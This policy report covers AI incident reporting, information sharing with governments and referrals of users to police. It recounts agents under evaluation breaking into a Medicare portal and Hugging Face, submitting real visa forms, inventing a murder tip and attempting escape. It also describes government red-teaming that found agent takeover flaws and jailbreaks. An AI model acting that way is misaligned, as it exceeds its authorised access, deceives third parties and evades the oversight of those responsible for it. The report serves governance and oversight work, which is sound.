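Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI said that the breach happened while it was evaluating the model, and that the agent accessed no personal health records.

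OpenAI emailed the government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, using Australian dates for both. Many accounts put the delay at 84 days because they combine the American date of the breach (June 18) with the Australian date of the email.

Almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the Australian government tabled in parliament in November, make it possible to break down the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence:

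| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not know | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but has not told Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| The email sits unread | September 10 to September 11 | 35 and a half hours |
| The agency checks the flaw and takes the portal offline | September 11 to September 15 | About 4 days |
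| News reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | By September 19 | 9 days after the email |

OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

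Kwon gave two explanations for the at least 29 days that followed. According to Information Age, he told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to establish more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That helps explain why OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tips about security flaws rather than to a minister.

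The email gives some idea of how much investigation was necessary. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI could presumably have learned most of this from the record of the run. It also wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of a lasting way back into the server, which would have taken longer to check.

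But the agency could have closed the portal without those reassurances once it knew where the flaw was. Its staff spent several days confirming the flaw themselves anyway, so OpenAI's extra weeks of analysis saved them little work. During those weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

Kwon came to much the same view, telling the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". The company now says it will notify affected parties even when it does not fully understand an incident.

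A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. California's would not have applied because nobody was hurt, and it would have required a report to California's government, not Australia's. If Australia had a similar rule and the deadline were counted from August 12, a 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to send its warning by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. A 48-hour limit would have required the warning by August 14, almost four weeks earlier. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days of the delay.

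Faster detection could have saved more time. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. One case is weak evidence, but this hack involved the same company and country as the earlier one, and the improvement was large.

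The Australian government also had trouble handling the warning once it arrived. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, rated the incident "low" impact. It told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, only after confirming the flaw. On September 19 an aide to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had contacted the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because they had first focused on checking and containing a cyber incident. The aide suggested contacting the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

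The security chief reasonably put closing the security hole first. But the institute, which was the body most likely to ask why the agent had broken in and whether other agents might do the same, heard about the breach only after the portal had been offline for four days.

The agency and the company also had to agree on when to tell the public. On September 18 the minister's staff read that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days, and they worried that it might announce the breach first. The security chief said he would seek an agreement that neither side would publish without the other. Such an agreement gives an agency time to fix a flaw, but it could delay news that other organisations need. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches later that month.

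### The visa forms and the false tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

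Sources disagree on when the applications were filed. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports one in May 2026 and 19 more that August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a partisan commentary, agrees on the first but dates the other 19 to August 2025. Hoefer writes only that the model filed them "across May and August", which fits the Greek account better. Anthropic contacted officials on October 8. If the Greek account is right, the State Department learned of the first application more than four months after it was filed and of the rest after five to ten weeks, but PJ Media's dates would mean that most went unreported for over a year.

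The delay was probably due in part to the order in which Anthropic searched its records. Its review began in July with cybersecurity evaluations, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. The company later extended the search to tests that deliberately allowed access, and then to less serious cases. It was sensible to start with the most likely source of serious harm, but this meant Anthropic didn't reach harmless-looking tasks, such as filling in forms, until late. None of the three accounts gives the date Anthropic found the visa applications, so readers cannot tell how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after.

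The time taken to notice a problem and the time taken to report it can be separated for another case in the same disclosure. On July 18 a Claude model under test came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It made up a sighting near the crime scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, PJ Media reports. The company took 72 days to notice the false tip and nine more to report it. Nine days is much better than OpenAI's 29, but still long for a message that only needed to tell the police to ignore the tip.

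A day before Anthropic told the Philadelphia police, its head of safeguards said at the Sydney hearing that the company would notify Australian authorities of any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner".

Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact. HuffPost Greece reports that the company nevertheless cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The White House task force, however, described the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems.

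### A demand from the White House

On October 9, the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement to the whole industry. It said companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", it said. The Force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

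The statement included no penalty for a company that stays silent, as PJ Media points out. By contrast, California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In an interview on October 12, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Force, mentioned existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. He also said that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Both agencies can act against companies that break existing law, but neither Kupor nor Clayton pointed to a law that makes silence about a control incident an offence in itself.

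The Force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of a committee on reporting and response. The White House asked him to develop ways for AI companies to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

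Jailbreaks make this assignment broad because people try to jailbreak chatbots all the time. If a company reported every successful attempt to the Pentagon, the few reports that mattered would be hard to find. Michael's committee will have to decide which jailbreaks matter enough to report.

On November 12 Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, an administration spokesperson said. The members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reports. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on November 30 that companies still decided how, when and what to report. That describes the Medicare and visa cases well but leaves out the reporting duties in California and Europe. The White House set up the Force for 120 days, so its term would end in mid-February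 2027 if counted from its first meeting.

### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for the AI governance research group, appeared on September 18, between the attack on Hugging Face and the visa disclosures. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use.
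3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

Recent events most strongly support the proposal to cover training and testing. The attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, the visa forms and the false murder tip all came from agents that their developers were training or testing, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to any of them.

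GovAI argues that near misses should be reported too, because they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. The failed escape attempt at OpenAI in May is a good example. But this could produce too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents did a million coding tasks a month, and a monitor flagged them as often as OpenAI's flagged GPT-6 Astra. If every flag counted as a near miss, the company would send about 630 reports a month, more than an office that normally handles wildfires could investigate. It would make more sense to require individual reports of the few near misses that could have caused serious harm, and monthly totals for the rest.

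OpenAI chose the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face and set the limits of their work. Rif Saurous of METR, one of the two groups involved, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The governor's panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to evaluations. That would remove some of the pressure if the state had staff who could judge an auditor's competence.

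Better tracing would have helped Hugging Face, which announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. A developer could, for example, route all its agents' traffic through addresses it has publicly registered. This would miss agents that find another way onto the internet, which are the ones victims most need to trace. Registered addresses would still speed up cases like the visa forms, where the model used a connection the company had given it.

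OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it had kept the records of the run. It said in early October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents. GovAI's fifth recommendation would require companies to keep such records but, as the brief summarises it, would not require them to search the records. Without a duty to search, a company that looks hard for incidents will have more to report, and more legal trouble, than one that doesn't look.

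Safe harbours are meant to reduce that penalty for honesty. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers could learn from such a report, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it to build a case. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies partly on how many incidents the company disclosed, has probably made other companies' lawyers more wary of disclosure.

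Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. A similar scheme for AI companies could stop officials from using a report against the company that sent it, while still letting victims sue over the damage and courts demand the original logs. Broader immunity would be hard to defend, because a company could escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting the result.

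In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum warns governments not to set deadlines too short for thorough analysis, a concern that applies to all of these proposals. The Forum represents companies that would have to meet the deadlines, but the concern is fair. A hasty report might name the wrong cause or the wrong company, and writing to regulators takes staff away from containing the incident.

None of GovAI's seven recommendations sets a deadline, so the warning applies more directly to the Californian panel's 48-hour deadline. The conflict is limited even there, because a company can give notice before it finishes its analysis. It can say within two days which system its agent entered and how to fix the vulnerability, then explain the cause weeks later, much as the European code already provides. OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach followed the Forum's reasoning, and an OpenAI executive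 later called the result "not good enough". OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

A 48-hour rule would do more harm if it demanded a full account of the cause, or if the authority published first reports before anyone had fixed the flaw. It would also achieve little if nobody was ready to read the reports. The Forum warns that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, and Services Australia's experience supports this. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox that the agency's security staff checked once a day.

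## Sharing knowledge that one side must keep secret

Much of what developers and security agencies could usefully tell each other is about risks that have not yet caused harm, such as a weakness in a safeguard or a foreign laboratory's interest in chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for the NIST workshop of May 2026 call this information sharing, an "ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge" among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It can run in any direction and has no deadline. Its purpose is to learn and to prevent harm, whereas incident reporting and response begin after something has gone wrong.

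The Forum stays out of mandatory reporting. Its own sharing covers three classes of information:

- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses** are flaws in a model that someone could exploit. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, along with the technical traces they leave.
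- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as advanced hacking or help with a biological weapon.

These classes suit developers better than security agencies. An agency might learn, for example, that engineers in a foreign weapons programme are asking a chatbot questions through ordinary paid accounts. The developer would want to know this, but it fits none of the classes. It is not a flaw or a capability, and it is not a "threat" in the Forum's sense because the engineers are not breaking into the model or manipulating it.

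A security agency may be unable to share what it knows with an AI developer. If the information came from an informant inside a programme it is monitoring, even acting on it is risky, because engineers whose accounts are closed may work out that somebody talked. The developer also has reasons to keep information private. Details of its safeguards would help attackers and competitors, it has promised its customers privacy, and a frank description of a failure could later be used against it in a lawsuit. So the agency cannot tell the developer exactly what to look for, and the developer cannot simply hand over its users' conversations for the agency to search.

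### A classifier built from secret knowledge

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of this problem. US law treats much information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, so a company cannot easily determine on its own which questions are dangerous. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the American nuclear stockpile. The resulting classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons was announced on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

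According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. Anthropic could therefore look for these signs without needing to know the secrets that explain why they matter.

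Testing the classifier raised the same difficulty. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the partners used invented conversations instead of real ones. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more (over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether each score matched the right label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

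In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures also show roughly what the test set contained. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. If *h* is the share of prompts that were weapons queries, then:

$$0.052 \times h = 0.038, \quad \text{so} \quad h \approx 0.73$$

About three-quarters of the prompts were therefore worrying. If there were 300 in all, only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 tries is a good result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

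That uncertainty matters much more in real use, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless. Suppose ten out of 10,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are worrying. A classifier that catches 94.8% of the worrying ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag nine or ten worrying conversations and about 100 harmless ones.

Anthropic saw false flags once it began running the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic but gives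 no error rate for that traffic.

The synthetic test measures how closely the classifier's results match NNSA's judgments on prompts that resemble NNSA's examples, but a real weapons engineer might phrase things quite differently. Anthropic also has to trust that the list of indicators is reasonably complete, since only people with clearance can compare it with the classified information behind it. NNSA, in turn, has to trust Anthropic's account of what happens on live traffic. Still, the partners checked a safeguard together while each kept its own secrets, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it.

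The method depends on experts being able to turn the secret into a recognisable pattern. It would be much less helpful for a warning that a particular group plans to try something next month, because the group's identity is both the secret and the useful part.

### Government testers with inside access

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic let American and British government testers see much that the companies normally keep secret. Both companies published accounts of the work on September 12 of that year.

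OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that CAISI, as the American centre was then called, got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, which helped the evaluators understand how the system's parts worked together. In July they tested the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, then built an attack that worked about half the time. The team told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

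In May, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

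The two teams met about once a week through August, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and others by retraining its classifiers. OpenAI gives no repair times for these, so the one-day figure covers only CAISI's two flaws and is little guide to how long it takes to strengthen a classifier.

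Anthropic opened its systems in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several early versions of the classifiers that guard Claude against jailbreaks, some of them before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with no protection, full protection and various levels in between, along with documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, so they knew how close each attempt had come to succeeding. At critical stages the teams were in touch every day. After the testers found one jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because blocking only that jailbreak would have left similar ones open. Anthropic doesn't say how long its repairs took either.

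Neither company lists the model's weights or customers' conversations among the things it shared. The testers evidently found serious faults without them, which suggests that a developer can be much more open with a government institute without giving away its most sensitive material.

The evidence comes mainly from the companies, which chose what to describe, though both governments endorsed their accounts. NIST wrote that the accounts described "concrete security improvements", and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) directed its readers to them. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that an attacker would probably have been flagged often enough to lose their account before finding a method that worked.

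All this access was voluntary, and a company can withdraw it. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected American organisations could use the model. UK AISI can still find problems in a later test, but a developer can change the safeguards most easily before release.

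### What the 2015 Act protects

The institutes worked under agreements with each company. A company that has no such agreement with its competitors or a security agency has to consider whether somebody could sue it for warning them. For instance, two rivals that share information about suspicious customers might face an antitrust complaint.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but distinct from the agency CISA) addresses this problem for ordinary hacking. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. CNA adds that it covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act also bars federal, state and local governments from using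 what companies share under it to regulate those companies' lawful activities, including through enforcement actions.

Two definitions determine whether any of this applies to an AI system that misbehaves without an attacker. The U.S. Code (2024) defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action involving an information system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm a system or its data, for example by exposing the data, altering it or making it unavailable. The definition does not mention a human attacker or malice. OpenAI's agents acted through information systems and without authority when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in seems to fit. A strict reader might object that software cannot try to do anything and so cannot make an "effort".

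The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators". Pillsbury's *Cyber Threat Indicator* quotes the definition as information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. This limits what a developer can safely share about its own agent. The stolen passwords the agent used and the flaws it exploited are indicators, but its task and written reasoning may not be, because a defender can usually identify the attack without them. Safety researchers most need the task and the reasoning, and CAISSI asks for both under the voluntary practices of October 2026.

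The table applies the definitions to five things a developer might want to share. Courts could read them differently.

| Information | Does the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| Signs that someone is using stolen passwords to reach a model's weights | Yes |
| Technical traces of an agent that broke into another company uninstructed | Probably |
| The task and reasoning that led the agent to do it | Doubtful |
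| A jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of a chatbot | Doubtful |
| A test showing that a model can help design a pathogen | No |

The Act may not cover the jailbreak, because it uses "security control" to mean something that protects an information system, whereas a chatbot's refusal to discuss nerve agents protects people outside it. The definition of "cybersecurity threat" in the U.S. Code (2020) also excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", which could describe a user who got a forbidden answer and did nothing else. The pathogen test appears to fall outside the Act because it involves no threat to any computer. In the Forum's terms, the Act covers most "threats", some "vulnerabilities" and few "capabilities of concern".

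A developer that shares an indicator with the government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it sends the indicator through the Department of Homeland Security's system, so one that writes directly to CAISI, in the Commerce Department, may not be protected.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. He told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the definitions cover a lot of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them, for example to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

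### Whether Congress renewed it

The Act was originally due to expire on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two periods in which the protections lapsed. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending bill extended the Act to December 11, 2026. As of December 4, Congress had not renewed it beyond that date.

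Members of both parties support a long renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal in the bill.

The obstacles are in the Senate and have little to do with AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking any long renewal that lacks an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The defence bill ran into disputes over its cost of more than $1 trillion and over the Iran war. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades.

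On December 3 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took the first procedural step towards a large bill that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. But *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiations were continuing and that Thune expected the text that weekend at the earliest. Even if the spending part passed, it could extend the Act by only a few more months.

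The uncertainty does not seem to have stopped companies that already share information. Daniel has not seen "too much change", though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining. That is a particular problem for AI, where many companies with something to share are new to such arrangements.

### A warning that could not find its way in

Legal protection does little good if nobody at the agency receives the message. In May 2026 Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, found 844 megabytes of CISA's sensitive data on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A contractor had put it in a public folder about six months earlier. It included administrators' keys to some of the agency's cloud servers.

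Valadon emailed the contractor and used CISA's online form for reporting vulnerabilities, but the agency intended that form for flaws affecting the wider community, not CISA itself. GitGuardian says the report eventually reached CISA through a separate coordination centre, personal contacts and a journalist, Brian Krebs. CISA acted quickly after Krebs contacted it on May 15, and the folder was gone within 26 hours of GitGuardian finding it. But KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the agency needed more than 48 hours to cancel the exposed keys.

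In its account that July, CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". It also had no plan for leaks of this kind and had to write one during the incident. Its logs showed no use of the keys outside its own systems, so the delay apparently did no damage.

KrebsOnSecurity reports that CISA ignored nine automated alerts, but according to Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach*, those alerts went to the contractor who owned the folder. The second version seems more likely, since GitGuardian's system automatically writes to the account that exposed the data. If so, CISA's own failure was the narrower one of having no obvious place for outsiders to report a leak of its data.

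The leak did not involve AI, but CISA is one of the agencies that AI companies are supposed to contact in an emergency. Valadon, a professional, knew whom to ask when the normal routes failed, but a hospital technician who notices an agent behaving strangely would probably give up sooner. Daniel has also seen fewer alerts from CISA over the past year, which he attributes to cuts in money and staff.

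CISA deserves some credit for publishing its mistakes. Six days later, it and four allied agencies advised software companies on how to receive vulnerability reports from researchers. They recommended acknowledging each report within two or three business days and keeping these reports separate from customer support, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026).

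### The case for an AI threat fusion centre

A fusion centre is an office where several organisations pool what they know about a danger. American states and cities set up dozens after the September 11 attacks in 2001 so that local police and federal agencies could compare information on terrorism. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes one for threats involving AI. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that deals with weapons of mass destruction.

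Hersman starts from June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic said the cause was a narrow jailbreak. Hersman thinks the government and the company improvised the rules because they had no shared facts and no standard process.

She expects information sharing to be harder for biology than for cybersecurity. Cyber attacks are common, and companies and agencies already have ways to exchange at least unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, much of what governments know about the people who might attempt one is highly classified, and no channel exists for sharing it with AI companies. She argues for building one before a crisis, while there is still time to establish trust.

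Hersman cites others who have reached similar conclusions. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal "fusion point" for information on AI risks, and two Washington research centres want the government to share more with developers.

The nuclear classifier partly supports the idea, since it shows that officials can turn classified knowledge into something a company can use. But this took more than a year for one subject and one company. A permanent centre could reuse the people, secure rooms and procedures. It would also reduce the number of channels needed. Six developers dealing separately with five agencies would need 30, compared with 11 if every organisation dealt with the centre.

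The older fusion centres are a less encouraging precedent, because pooling information did not ensure that anyone had something useful to contribute. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that much of the intelligence the centres sent to the Department of Homeland Security was late, of poor quality or unrelated to terrorism, although the department disputed the findings.

Security clearances would cause practical problems too. They are normally open only to US citizens, and AI companies employ many researchers from other countries. A developer might have five people who can read the centre's warnings but are not allowed to explain them to the engineers who have to change the model. To help most safety teams, the centre would therefore have to produce unclassified versions, as NNSA did with its list, which is slow work for specialists.

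It is also unclear why a new body would do this better than an existing one. CAISSI already has testing agreements and a task force of experts from other agencies, and the NSA's centre works with companies and has the relevant intelligence. Giving one of them the job and enough staff might be quicker. Neither is an obvious choice for biology, though, so Hersman's case for a new body is strongest there.

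### Candour and enforcement

Companies may tell the centre very little if it can pass what they say to people who could punish them. A safety team's early suspicions are often wrong. If sharing one could lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a product, the company's lawyers will want to wait until the team is certain, and by then the warning may be too late to help anyone else.

The law can discourage sharing even when officials mean no harm. Some reporting deadlines start once a company has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Under such a rule, if a company's safety team asks about odd log entries at a meeting and an analyst from another organisation recognises them as a break-in, the company then has a legal deadline to report it. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum warns governments against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties.

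The known cases moderately support this objection. CAISI and UK AISI, which received so much from the companies in 2025, had no power to punish them, and neither did NNSA in its work on the classifier. But OpenAI told the European Commission, which can fine it, about the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was serious and bound to become public, so the case is weaker evidence of whether a company would volunteer an early suspicion. Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which cannot penalise anyone, so removing the threat of punishment does not guarantee access.

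One remedy is to separate fact-finding from punishment. A bill that House Republicans introduced in November 2026 would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could investigate major incidents and recommend changes but would have no power to regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The 2015 Act similarly limits the regulatory use of cyber threat indicators.

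Strict separation can leave a known danger unaddressed. Suppose a developer tells the fusion centre that its model gives dangerous help with pathogens, then keeps selling it unchanged. Officials at the centre would know about the danger but could not tell the one authority able to act. A company might even share a problem with the centre early to prevent a regulator from acting on it.

As with a safe harbour for incident reports, a rule could protect what the company said at the centre but still let a regulator use its own powers to demand the test results and logs. The regulator might not know enough to ask for them, so the rule would also need an exception for immediate danger to life. Each exception gives the company's lawyers another reason for caution, so exceptions should be narrow and the company should know their terms before it shares anything.

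## When a developer should report a user to the authorities

A developer makes a referral when it tells police or a security agency about a particular user without being asked. A referral always names someone, which a warning about a weak safeguard need not do. Referrals are also different from reports of what an AI system did by itself, and from answers to official requests. Governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI for user data in the first half of 2026, for example, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Before making a referral, the developer has to judge whether a stranger is dangerous, often from text alone.

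### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company gets from a conversation to a referral:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, look for signs that a user is breaking the rules.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, finds a violation or passes it on for closer review.
3. If the violation is serious enough, the company closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another.
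4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation. If the company finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police.

When a company bans a user, it usually doesn't report them to the authorities. For example, someone who asks for help writing a bomb threat as a prank has broken the rules, but the company may see no reason to think anybody is in danger.

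Safety teams, police and intelligence agencies look for different things in the same account. Suppose a user spends three weeks asking a chatbot about the guards' shifts at a power station and how its alarms work. The safety team asks whether he has broken its usage policy and how much damage the answers could do. It can close his account on suspicion because it runs a private service. Police want to know whether he is likely to attack, and how soon. They can often visit him at home with little evidence, but they generally need signs of a crime or an emergency to search his home or arrest him.

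An intelligence agency would want to know who the user works for. If he works for a foreign government, his questions show what that government is trying to learn, and the agency may prefer to leave the account open and watch it. A ban would prevent this and might also alert him before the police arrive.

OpenAI's "imminent and credible" test is similar to the one police use, but OpenAI's staff have to apply it without police records. They can read the conversation but can't check whether the user owns a gun.

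### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then an educator and five students at the local secondary school, before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not refer it to the police. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI's threshold for referral was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said it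 tries to avoid excessive referrals because of privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That wording does not make clear whether the reviewers doubted that the user was serious or only doubted that an attack was near. The difference matters because at least seven months passed between the ban and the shooting. If the user had no plan in June, the reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still missed someone who would kill in February.

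British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in September. It alleges that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the company's leaders declined (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested this allegation, and the province was still waiting for the chat logs when it sued.

The police had information that OpenAI lacked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny* reports that they had once removed guns from the attacker's home and later returned them, and that they knew about a history of mental health problems. A referral would have let an officer consider the guns and the conversations together. It is impossible to say whether that would have prevented the attack. The outcome would have depended partly on when the police returned the guns and what the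 law allowed them to do.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI found a second account, but only after the attacker's name became public.

In her letter, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She said OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may be dangerous without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

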